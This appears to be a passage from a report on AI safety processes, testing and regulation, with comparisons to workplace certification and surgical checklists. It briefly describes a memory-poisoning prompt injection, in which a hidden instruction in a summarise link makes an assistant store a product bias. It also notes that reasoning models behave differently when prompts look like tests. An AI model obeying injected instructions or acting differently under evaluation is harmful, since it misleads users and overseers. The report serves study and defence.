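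That argument also makes Anthropic's explanation less reassuring. If Claude is less reliable when developers use it without the safeguards, every company that builds on the developer interface has to supply its own, and some won't know they need to. The software company in the electricity example rents its model this way, so it can't assume that a safety score published for the model developer's own chatbot applies to a chatbot with different instructions, no web search and a different filter.

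A better process would mostly fix this. The team has to test the finished product in the form users will get, and count wrong answers instead of searches. Election information also changes after a test, so somebody has to keep checking until the polls close. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers. A company can do that quickly once it knows about the errors, but it doesn't help a voter who has already missed the deadline.

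### Right once, wrong the next time

A team can test the finished product and still get a misleading score if it asks each question only once. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured this problem in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups, each with an original and three close variants that differ in details such as names, word order or layout. Eighteen models answered every question six times.

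The usual score is the share of answers that are right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues added a stricter one, the chance that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, which means 16 correct answers out of 16. If the model got a question right c times out of six, the chance that four tries picked at random from the six were all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

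where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. With five right answers out of six, the single-try score is 83 per cent, but the stricter figure is 5/15, or 33 per cent. Multiplying the figures for the four questions gives the score for the group.

The five most consistent models scored 96 to 98 per cent on a single try but averaged 86 per cent on the stricter measure. The table covers four models, three of them at two settings. "Effort" is how much reasoning the model does before it answers, which a developer can often reduce to save time and money.

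| Model | Effort | Right on a single try | Right 16 times out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Highest | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Low | 94.9% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Highest | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Low | 96.9% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Low | 90.9% | 63.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Highest | 91.2% | 63.0% |

If the pass mark were 90 per cent on a single try, every row would pass. A product team might then switch GPT-6.2 Astra to low effort, see the single-try score fall by 3 points, and decide that the saving was worth it, even though the stricter score would have fallen by 18 points. The same change made no real difference to Gemini 4 Neon, so the team has to test its own model at its own setting rather than rely on a general rule about effort. These results are also better evidence than the voting dispute that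 the same model can be less reliable in one product than in another.

On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions that it got right on some tries. Repeating a question exposes answers that vary. A question that a model always gets wrong will show up on the first try, but only if someone asks it in the right form. When one of the twelve best models had trouble with a group of four questions, it was usually with only one of them. A tester who had written just one of the four, chosen at random, would have had a three in four chance of missing the problem.

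Buying a second model from another company may not help much, because different models can fail on the same question. In one group of four question variants about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. The models failed 78 of 108 tries on that variant, but only 11 of 324 on the other three combined.

Nobody was hurt in this study, and its scores are not error rates for ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed. Misread pictures accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, so the results matter more for a chatbot that reads photographs of electricity meters than for one that handles only text. Individual human testers got 91 per cent of the original questions right, below the best models' single-try scores, and the researchers did not check how consistently people answer when asked repeatedly.

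Still, single-try testing does have a weakness, and a company can fix much of it before release. If the electricity team ran four versions of each of its 2,000 trial conversations, four times per version, it would have 32,000 conversations to grade, which is manageable with an AI grader. It could also base the pass mark on the stricter score for questions where one wrong answer could kill somebody, and keep the ordinary score for questions about billing dates.

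Repeating a test works less well when faults are rare. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 3,000 tries to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that appears in one reply in 1,000, and about 300,000 for one in 100,000. The company can't run that many tries for every question, so it will find its rarest faults in real conversations, if it finds them at all.

More tries don't help if the test is unrealistic. Microsoft's researchers found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, complying with harmful requests more often when they seem hypothetical or free of consequences. In that experiment, an artificial test would have made the models look more dangerous than they are in use, but a company can't assume that unrealistic tests will always overstate the danger.

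### A gap between Copilot and the audit log

Some faults don't show up in any one product. Outside researchers found that Microsoft's central audit log missed files opened through Copilot because of a flaw in the connection between the two. Companies use such logs to find out who has read a confidential document, so a missing entry could hide a theft.

Microsoft does not describe the checks that this part of Copilot had passed, but Copilot and the log could each have passed separate tests. Somebody testing Copilot would check that it opens only files that the user is allowed to see. Somebody testing the log would check that opening a file in Word creates an entry. Neither tester has an obvious reason to open a file through Copilot and then look for the entry in the log.

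Ordinary monitoring would not have revealed the flaw either, because the central log was missing the relevant events and would have shown a security analyst nothing suspicious. Microsoft could investigate only because a second, more detailed set of logs had recorded those events, which makes its finding of no harm to customers fairly reassuring. The company has since repaired the central log and used the second set to speed up its searches for other threats.

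A better version of the same process could have caught this before release. The test takes only a few minutes, but it is hard to think of because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of systems. Twenty connected systems form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and no team will test them all. It is more practical to list the protections that customers depend on, such as access limits, deletion and audit records, and check that each one still works when somebody does the same job through the new product.

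Microsoft accepts that assessing individual models at a single point in time works less well as products combine several models with tools, permissions and memory. Its researchers have described an attack they call "AI recommendation poisoning", which depends on such a combination. A "summarize with AI" button on a web page contains a link with a hidden instruction to favour a certain product in future recommendations. When the user clicks the button, the assistant opens, follows the instruction and stores it in memory. A tester who tried each feature separately might find nothing wrong, even though the user gets biased advice weeks later without knowing why.

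Product teams usually test whether their software does what they designed it to do. Attackers and independent researchers start with a goal, such as obtaining a confidential file, and try any route to it. A company can hire people to do this before release, as Microsoft and Google do with their red teams, but customers will later connect the product to systems the red team never saw. To learn about flaws in those connections, the company depends on reports from outsiders. It also needs enough records to check whether anyone else found a flaw before it was reported.

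## When does following the process take the place of making products safe?

When a company finds a gap in its checks, it usually adds a step. The new step reduces harm only if it changes a product or how people use it, but staff get credit for completing the paperwork either way. Over time, they may treat the paperwork as the goal. Sociologists and safety researchers have studied this problem for about fifty years, mostly outside AI. The best AI evidence so far comes from a New York City law on hiring software and from the safety plans that leading developers publish.

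### Why organisations adopt steps that may not work

In the 1970s most theorists assumed that organisations create departments, policies and procedures because these are the most effective way to coordinate complicated work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, proposed that organisations also adopt certain structures, such as safety programmes, because society comes to expect them of any responsible organisation. On their account, adopting these structures gives an organisation legitimacy whether or not they work.

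These structures often get in the way of daily work. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations cope by decoupling, or leaving a gap between the formal structure and what people actually do. Managers avoid inspecting results too closely and rely on "a logic of confidence and good faith". For example, the company behind the electricity chatbot might set up an ethics board because its customers expect one. The board would meet every three months, while the engineers release something every week. Nobody would check whether the board's advice had ever changed a product, because the answer might be embarrassing.

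If Meyer and Rowan are right, companies in the same industry should end up with similar structures and seldom measure whether those structures work. Microsoft and Google fit this description, since both organise their work under NIST's four headings and neither publishes harm rates by product. But this could also be because the headings are sensible and harm is hard to measure. The case for decoupling would be stronger if the companies' findings never affected their products, but they sometimes clearly do, as with Copilot Health's follow-up questions.

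Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how US employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination but were vague about what employers had to do. Employers created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaints procedures. Edelman called these symbolic structures, which demonstrate attention to the law whether or not they change who gets hired. Courts then increasingly accepted the existence of such structures as evidence that an employer had complied. Edelman's account therefore predicts that companies will help define compliance and that the law will then adopt their definition, which decoupling alone does not predict. This could happen in AI, where several new laws rely on plans that companies write themselves.

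Power (1999), in *The Audit Society*, argues that people demand more from audits than audits can deliver, and that audits can have harmful side effects because they impose their own values on the organisation. On this account, an organisation under audit will reshape its work into forms that an auditor can check. An AI team would come to prefer a test that produces a number over an expert's feeling that something is wrong, because the feeling is harder to document. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, responds to critics with a model in which keeping an audit trail gradually shapes the organisation that keeps it.

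Rae and Provan (2019) draw a useful distinction for product teams in *Safety work versus the safety of work*. Safety work is what an organisation does in the name of safety, such as risk assessments, meetings and reports, while the safety of work is the actual prevention of injury. Because prevention is extremely difficult to measure, organisations tend to rely on evidence of safety work instead.

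In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, Provan and Rae (2020) gave three reasons why organisations do safety work: to demonstrate safety to outsiders, to show themselves that they care, and to keep a management system running. An organisation can do all three without making anybody safer. Provan had come across a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product from a hardware shop.

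One suggestion is to trace the causal chain from each activity to the person at risk. For the electricity chatbot, the rule that hands a customer on a ventilator to a human agent has a very short chain. The impact assessment has a longer one, because it can't protect anyone unless somebody reads it, notices the problem and persuades the engineers to fix it. The assessment can still be useful, since the handover rule may exist only because of it.

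### When completed reviews become the target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it to make decisions. The social scientist Donald Campbell made a similar point. Wright and colleagues (2024) write in *Null Compliance* that the problem is worst near a cut-off. Their examples are school tests that decide graduation and scientists who adjust their analyses to reach a threshold for publication.

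Review completion rates are an easy example. Suppose the software company launches 100 products a year and 20 of them have a serious fault. Its reviewers have time to examine 80 products carefully, and they catch three quarters of the faults in the products they review. The company then tells managers that their bonuses depend on reviewing every product. It hires no more reviewers, so the existing ones hurry and now catch only half of the faults.

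| | Before the target | After the target |
|---|---|---|
| Products reviewed before launch | 80 | 100 |
| Faulty products among those reviewed | 16 | 20 |
| Faulty products caught | 12 | 10 |
| Faulty products that reach customers | 8 | 10 |

The completion rate has risen to 100 per cent, while the number of faulty products reaching customers has gone up by a quarter. The rate was a reasonable sign of how much checking took place until the target was introduced, after which it mostly reflected managers' desire to earn their bonuses.

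The target of reviewing everything would improve on the old arrangement if the quicker reviews caught more than 60 per cent of the faults. But managers can't tell from the completion rate whether the reviews catch that many, because the rate is 100 per cent either way.

### Deadlines, authority and incentives

People who run safety programmes often see the problem but can do little about it. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals concentrated on administration, social activities and demonstrating safety, and that it was harder for them to change the physical conditions of work within their organisations. They often could not say what a task was meant to achieve, and line managers' objectives took priority over their advice.

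Something similar seems to happen in technology companies. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied employees responsible for bringing ethics into product development, and found that companies' policies, practices and outcomes did not match. The employees struggled to get attention for ethics in companies organised around product launches. Their managers rewarded progress on metrics, which were a poor fit for ethics work, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Raising concerns was also personally risky.

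Studies like these examine small groups in depth, so they can't show how common the problem is. But they help explain how decoupling can happen without anyone intending to deceive. An engineer with a launch on Friday and a reviewer with no power to delay it can both act in good faith and still produce a file that has no effect on the product. Adding another form would give them both less time to examine the product.

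### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools every year for differences by race and sex. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

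The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. US federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with it, although other discrimination laws would apply. An employer that used a fair tool without an audit would violate Local Law 144.

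In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students spend up to 30 minutes per employer looking for the required documents, as a job seeker might. Of 391 employers, the researchers confirmed that 18 had published audit reports, 13 had published notices, and only 11 had published both.

Wright and colleagues could not conclude that the other 373 employers, which had no audit report, had broken the law. Some may not use such tools at all. Others may have decided their tools are out of scope, because the law covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how they described their hiring. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers use the term "null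 compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. The researchers put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiff. In a related interview study, auditors said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Yet only 9 of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found in published reports were below the rule's threshold of 0.8. This is the pattern we would expect if employers hid bad results, though the researchers can't prove that they did.

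*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gathered a larger collection of 116 audits published by early November 2024 and found that 53 per cent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This less favourable result is compatible with the earlier one, because a single audit can contain many ratios and the larger collection covers a longer period.

Gerchick and colleagues also found that 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. To see how much this matters, add 50 applicants of unknown sex to the earlier example. If x applicants are missing and they could all belong to one group, that group's true selection rate lies between

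selected / (applied + x) and (selected + x) / (applied + x)

This puts the women's rate between 40/150 and 90/150, or 27 to 60 per cent. If the men's rate stays at 50 per cent, the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2, so an applicant can learn very little from the published 0.8.

Across the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this assumption, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

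Some audits had little connection with real hiring. The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. An auditor can also use test data if there is too little real data, and in one case the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores tend to look fair even if the real tool is biased.

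The law has still changed what some employers do. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using AI hiring tools for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that others avoided the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. Whether applicants benefited depends on what replaced the tools. Human recruiters discriminate too, and no law requires employers to disclose their recruiters' bias. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination.

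### Scoring the developers' safety plans

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks, plans for managing catastrophic risks from their most advanced models, such as help with building biological weapons. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored each plan on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent, and others checked the results. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

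The median overall score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The last column of the table shows what a company would score if it copied the best answer that any of the twelve gave on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Best answers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
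| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who checks. The median governance score was 20 per cent, even though companies could borrow much of what they lacked from one another. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. But seven scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior risk officer was also zero. Most of the plans therefore describe how the company will decide without giving anyone independent a clear role in questioning the decision.

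The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational and point out that older industries took decades to develop such practices. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped write the plan of G42, an AI company that came third. The rankings also depend on which evidence the assessor considers. Meta scored 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent, whereas another project, AI Lab Watch, looked at broader evidence and gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent.

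More importantly, these scores are for documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the accompanying report on its evaluations, despite having committed to share such results. A company can also get credit for defining a danger threshold even if it sets the threshold so high that a dangerous model passes. Stelling and colleagues did not measure harm, so Anthropic's score of 34 per cent does not mean that its products are four times as safe as Cohere's.

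Goodhart's law could easily apply to this kind of scoring too. If investors and regulators begin to rely on it, the easiest way for a company to gain 20 points will be to rewrite its plan. For now, a low score at least indicates weak accountability, because outsiders can't hold a company to a promise it never clearly made.

### What the newer laws check

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company faces a fine of up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. This mainly tests whether a company follows a plan it wrote itself. It could also encourage vague plans, because it is harder to show that a developer broke a promise to test "as appropriate" than a promise to repeat its tests every three months.

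New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Incident reports are the part of both laws closest to an outcome test, because they record things that have gone wrong. But they cover only serious events, so a regulator could not use them to measure how often a product gives ordinary users bad advice.

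Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). What the auditors check matters as much as their independence. Comparing a company's records with its framework shows whether the company followed its process, but repeating the safety tests on the finished product, or examining what happened to users, gives much better evidence of whether the product is safe. New York City's experience suggests that auditors will also need direct access to the developer's data, and that someone other than the developer should publish the results.

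In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice. They must then write their own framework, which has to meet set criteria, and give it to the EU's AI Office.

Commitment 8 of the Code addresses the weakness that Stelling and colleagues found in governance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people in these roles enough money, staff, computing power and information, and promote a healthy risk culture. The resources requirement is valuable because a company could otherwise fill the four roles with people who have no means of doing the work. But Commitment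 8, like ISO/IEC 42001, covers how a company organises itself and not the safety of its products.

Regulators understandably check plans when they can't observe the work itself. Rae described road crews in Australia that even their own company could find only by phoning the supervisor, so no inspector could see how they worked when nobody was watching. An AI regulator can't observe millions of conversations either. For catastrophic risks, measuring outcomes could mean waiting for the catastrophe, so checking the plan may be the only option before then. The case for checking plans instead of outcomes is much weaker for hiring software, which makes enough decisions for an auditor to count the results.

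### What paperwork is good for

Much of the evidence against paperwork exists because companies were legally required to publish documents or had promised in writing to do so. Gerchick and colleagues could expose weak audits because the law required employers to publish them. Outsiders could criticise xAI for the missing report because the company had committed in writing to share its results.

Written procedures also make it easier to hold people responsible. If a file names the manager who accepted a risk, an investigator knows whom to ask, and the manager has a personal reason to read the file before signing it. Enforcement is also quicker, because a regulator can establish within days that a company has not published a framework, whereas proving that a chatbot's advice injured someone could take years.

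Rae and Provan argue that organisations may need safety work to make sense of safety in an uncertain world, and that without it they could not persuade others that they were doing enough to be allowed to operate. This is a good reason for a company to do some safety work that does not directly prevent injuries, but it does not make that work evidence that injuries have fallen.

Procedures adopted for show can also become real. András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) describes a government agency in a post-communist country where a largely ceremonial policy became actual practice as the staff changed. The same could happen to the software company's ethics board. The company hires a lawyer to run it, mainly to reassure customers. She takes the job seriously, reads the chatbot file, and asks why a customer who writes "my husband's breathing machine" doesn't reach a human agent. Because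 the company has publicly promised that the board reviews every high-risk product, her managers find it awkward to ignore her. If she can also delay the launch, the engineers will have to fix the rule first.

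## Did standard safety processes reduce harm in other industries?

Factories, hospitals and software companies have used standard safety processes for long enough that researchers can compare injuries, deaths and security flaws before and after. Harm has usually fallen, sometimes by a lot, but the size of the drop varies widely between studies, and some of the best-known results look weaker on closer reading.

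### Certificates for workplace safety

OHSAS 18001, first published in 1999, was a standard for how companies manage their workers' health and safety. To be certified, a company had to put certain processes in place, but it didn't have to reach any particular injury rate. The same is true of ISO 45001, which has since replaced it. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, also depends on processes rather than safety outcomes.

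Companies choose whether to apply for safety certification, so simply comparing certified workplaces with uncertified ones would be misleading. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) addressed this by combining certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. They found that the sites that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable sites. A customer who picks a certified supplier is therefore likely to get a safer one, even if certification itself did not improve safety.

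To estimate the effect of certification, the researchers matched certified sites with similar uncertified ones and compared changes over time in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a factory has ten injuries in the year before certification and seven in the year after, while similar uncertified factories go from ten to nine. The estimated effect of certification is only the difference between nine and seven, a reduction of about 22 per cent. Using this method, Viswanathan and colleagues estimated that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20 per cent, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24 per cent.

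This is good evidence, but weaker than a randomised trial. If a factory hires a new safety manager who applies for the certificate and also replaces a dangerous old press, the estimate of the certificate's effect will include the effect of the new press.

In Spain, certificates were more common where work was more dangerous. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) reports that, in a survey of 5,147 firms, 45 per cent of building firms had a certificate, compared with 29 per cent of organisations in public administration and education. This is compatible with the American finding, because it may be that firms in dangerous industries want certificates more, while the safer sites within each industry apply for them.

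Certified Spanish firms had 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and uncertified ones had 62, but certification explained very little of the variation between firms. Certified firms had a higher rate of fatal accidents, at 0.59 per 1,000 employees against 0.05, but the gap was statistically significant in only one sector, and a few deaths can change such a low rate. The survey covered only one period, so we can't tell from it whether firms became safer after certification. The researchers suspect that many firms adopted the standard mainly for their image.

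The Iranian paper *A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001* (Ghahramani and Summala, 2017) compared three certified manufacturers with three uncertified ones from 1999 to 2009 and found no clear effect overall. One certified company's average fell from 15.9 injuries per 100 employees a year to 4.9. However, its rate had already fallen from 20.3 to 15.9 in the two years before the year of certification, so certification can't account for all of the improvement.

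The other two certified companies hardly changed. But one of them had between 3 and 18 injuries a year, and the number varied so much that a real improvement of 20 per cent would have been almost impossible to detect. The study therefore doesn't contradict the American estimate. Ghahramani and Summala also warn that companies may have failed to register some injuries, perhaps deliberately, especially after certification. If so, certification could reduce recorded injuries without making workers safer.

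Better evidence was scarce for a long time. Robson, Clarke and colleagues (2007) reviewed the research on all kinds of safety management systems in *Effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions*. They found 13 studies of adequate quality, only one of them high quality. The results were mostly positive and none were negative, but the reviewers considered them too weak and too varied to recommend for or against such systems.

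### When a safety certificate works

Much larger studies have since come from Canada, where firms in several provinces can earn a Certificate of Recognition by passing an audit of their safety management. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification Program* (McLeod and Macpherson, 2024) studied the certificate in Alberta, and *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system lead to...* (Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) studied it in Ontario. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026) covers a newer Ontario scheme, the Health and Safety Excellence program. All three compare changes in participating firms with changes in similar firms that did not take part.

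The table shows results for lost-time injuries, meaning injuries that keep a worker off work. The Excellence program figures exclude COVID-19 claims.

| Scheme | Participating firms | Lost-time injuries, relative to similar firms | Where the effect was weak or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberta certificate, 2000–2015 | 14,377 | Down 14% | Weaker in a version for small employers |
| Ontario certificate, 2009–2020 | 346 | Down 28% | Small firms; firms outside construction |
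| Ontario Excellence program | 1,680 | Limited overall; down 19% in manufacturing and 8% in larger firms | Small firms; construction; health care |

Small firms benefited least in all three studies, perhaps because nobody in a six-person firm has time to run a management system. The results by industry are harder to explain. Ontario's certificate worked in construction but not elsewhere, while the province's newer scheme showed no apparent benefit in construction. A company that read only one of these studies could be misled about where a standard process helps.

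The results also depend heavily on how harm is measured. In Alberta, lost-time injuries fell by 14 per cent, but disabling injuries, which include cases where the worker stays on modified duties, fell by only 3 per cent. In Ontario, Macpherson and McLeod found no reduction in injuries that involved no lost working time. Some certified firms may therefore have become better at finding light duties for injured workers, which helps the workers but doesn't prevent injuries. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the American study the cases that led to a transfer or restricted duties fell more than the total. Still, an AI company that counts only its most serious incidents could also report progress when it has only moved some cases into a milder category.

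Some parts of the process seem to matter more than others. Even among certified firms in western Canada, injury rates differed between those with high and low audit scores, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019). Link2Build's *Measuring the 'COR effect'* reports that most of that difference came from six of the audit's 14 elements: hazard assessment and control, training and communication, inspections, investigations, emergency preparedness, and records. A firm could score well on average across all 14 elements while neglecting the six most closely associated with injuries.

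Evidence on the successor standard, ISO 45001, is more limited. *The consequences of ISO 45001* (Joo and Baek, 2023) matched certified Korean workplaces with uncertified ones. The certified workplaces had a more safety-friendly internal environment, but injuries and deaths did not differ significantly between the two groups. Joo and Baek point out that the standard was still new in Korea and that certification does not require good results.

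The studies that followed firms over time suggest that certification probably reduces injuries in larger firms, with most estimates between 10 and 30 per cent. That reduction is worthwhile, but even after a 20 per cent reduction, a workplace that would have had ten injuries still has eight, and workers cannot tell from a certificate whether their own workplace improved.

### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist is a more direct intervention than a management standard. The surgical team confirms its 19 items aloud, some before the anaesthetic, some before the first cut, and the rest before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items guard against a specific mistake, such as operating on the wrong side of the body. Others get the team talking, for example by having everyone introduce themselves by name and role.

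*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The study compared 3,733 patients treated before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the rate of major complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent.

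The researchers also recorded how often teams carried out six of the safety measures, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges. The results for individual hospitals are harder to explain than the averages.

| Hospital | All six measures, before | All six measures, after | Complications, before | Complications, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% | 94.2% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 55.3% | 7.8% | 6.3% |
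| 3 | 30.8% | 51.0% | 13.5% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 67.1% | 63.7% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 1.4% | 18.1% | 10.1% | 9.7% |
| 7 | 46.7% | 92.1% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 51.7% | 6.1% | 3.6% |

Complications fell at every hospital, but the fall was statistically significant at only three. The gap between the best and worst hospitals shrank from 15.3 to 6.1 percentage points, which is some of the most direct evidence that a standard process can make results more alike. However, most of the narrowing came from hospital 5, without which the gap shrank only from 7.4 to 6.1 points.

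Hospital 5 probably improved because more of its patients received antibiotics correctly. Their share rose from 30 to 96 per cent, and wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent. Hospital 1 is harder to explain. Its teams were already carrying out all six measures for 94 per cent of patients and continued to do so, yet complications fell by 40 per cent. Better communication might be responsible. The staff might also have been more careful because they knew about the study, or the hospital might have had an unusually bad few months beforehand.

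Haynes and colleagues accept that they could not isolate the cause. They did not assign hospitals at random, and along with the checklist, each hospital had a local project leader, management support, training, and a list of its own weaknesses from the first phase. Three hospitals also changed where staff gave antibiotics. A hospital that only printed the checklist would not have been doing the same thing.

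### Why Ontario's hospitals didn't get the same result

Ontario tried the surgical checklist on a much larger scale, and in 2010 it began requiring hospitals to report publicly on their use of it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (David Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared three months before adoption with three months afterwards at 101 hospitals. It covered 109,341 patients before and 106,360 after, making it the largest of the 13 studies in a 2024 review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*.

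In Ontario, the death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant. If deaths had fallen by the same proportion as in the eight hospitals, the Ontario rate would have dropped to about 0.4 per cent, and a study this large would almost certainly have detected that. The results were still compatible with a smaller reduction in deaths, of up to about 20 per cent.

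Hospitals reported very high compliance, but the figures were self-reported. In an editorial published with the study, Lucian Leape, a prominent patient safety researcher, argued that the most likely explanation for the study's result was that many teams had not really used the checklist. If a nurse ticks all the boxes while the surgeon is still washing, the hospital's compliance figure is the same as if the whole team had stopped to talk. Leape also thought three months was too short for a hospital to change how its surgeons work.

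Leape may be right, but the same explanation could be used to excuse any bad result, much as a company could claim that a failed AI review can't have been done properly. It is also plausible that Ontario's hospitals were already doing most of what was on the list and so had less to gain. The 2009 study may also have overestimated the benefit, as small studies without a control group often do.

A Norwegian trial is the best evidence that the benefit was real. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), used a stepped-wedge design, in which groups start using the checklist one after another in random order and those still waiting serve as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9 to 12.4 per cent, according to slides Haugen (2018) presented in Madrid. That is a relative fall of 38 per cent, close to the 36 per cent in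 the 2009 study. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 15 per cent of the time. The trial covered only two hospitals, so it provides little evidence of what happens when a government requires the checklist everywhere.

Scotland introduced the surgical checklist nationally as part of a wider patient-safety programme. *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland* (Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues, 2018) reports that its introduction was associated with a 36.6 per cent relative fall in deaths among surgical patients, with no similar trend among other hospital patients. The comparison makes it less likely that general improvements in Scottish hospitals explain the fall, but it can't separate the checklist's effect from that of the rest of the programme.

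González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, examined three meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. All three linked the surgical checklist to fewer complications and deaths, but confidence in them was "critically low", partly because most of the underlying studies were observational.

*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, a 2016 review of 25 studies, includes an American study by Tillman and colleagues. Infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1 to 11.5 per cent once staff began using the checklist. After heart surgery they rose from 7.4 to 13.9 per cent, and across all types of operation they barely changed. The rise after heart surgery could easily be chance, and because so many types of operation were compared, the fall after bowel surgery might be too. But a checklist can suit one kind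 of operation much better than another without the difference showing in the average.

On balance, the checklist probably prevents complications when teams use it properly, but a hospital's report that its teams used it is not good evidence that they did.

### Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle

After a series of damaging computer worms, Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told staff in 2002 to put security ahead of new features. In 2004 Microsoft made the Security Development Lifecycle, a standard security process, mandatory for most of its products. Developers receive security training and list the ways an attacker might abuse their design. They avoid programming functions known to be dangerous, run tools that search the code for flaws, and submit the product to a final security review. Like a responsible-AI process, the Lifecycle applies the same steps to very different products.

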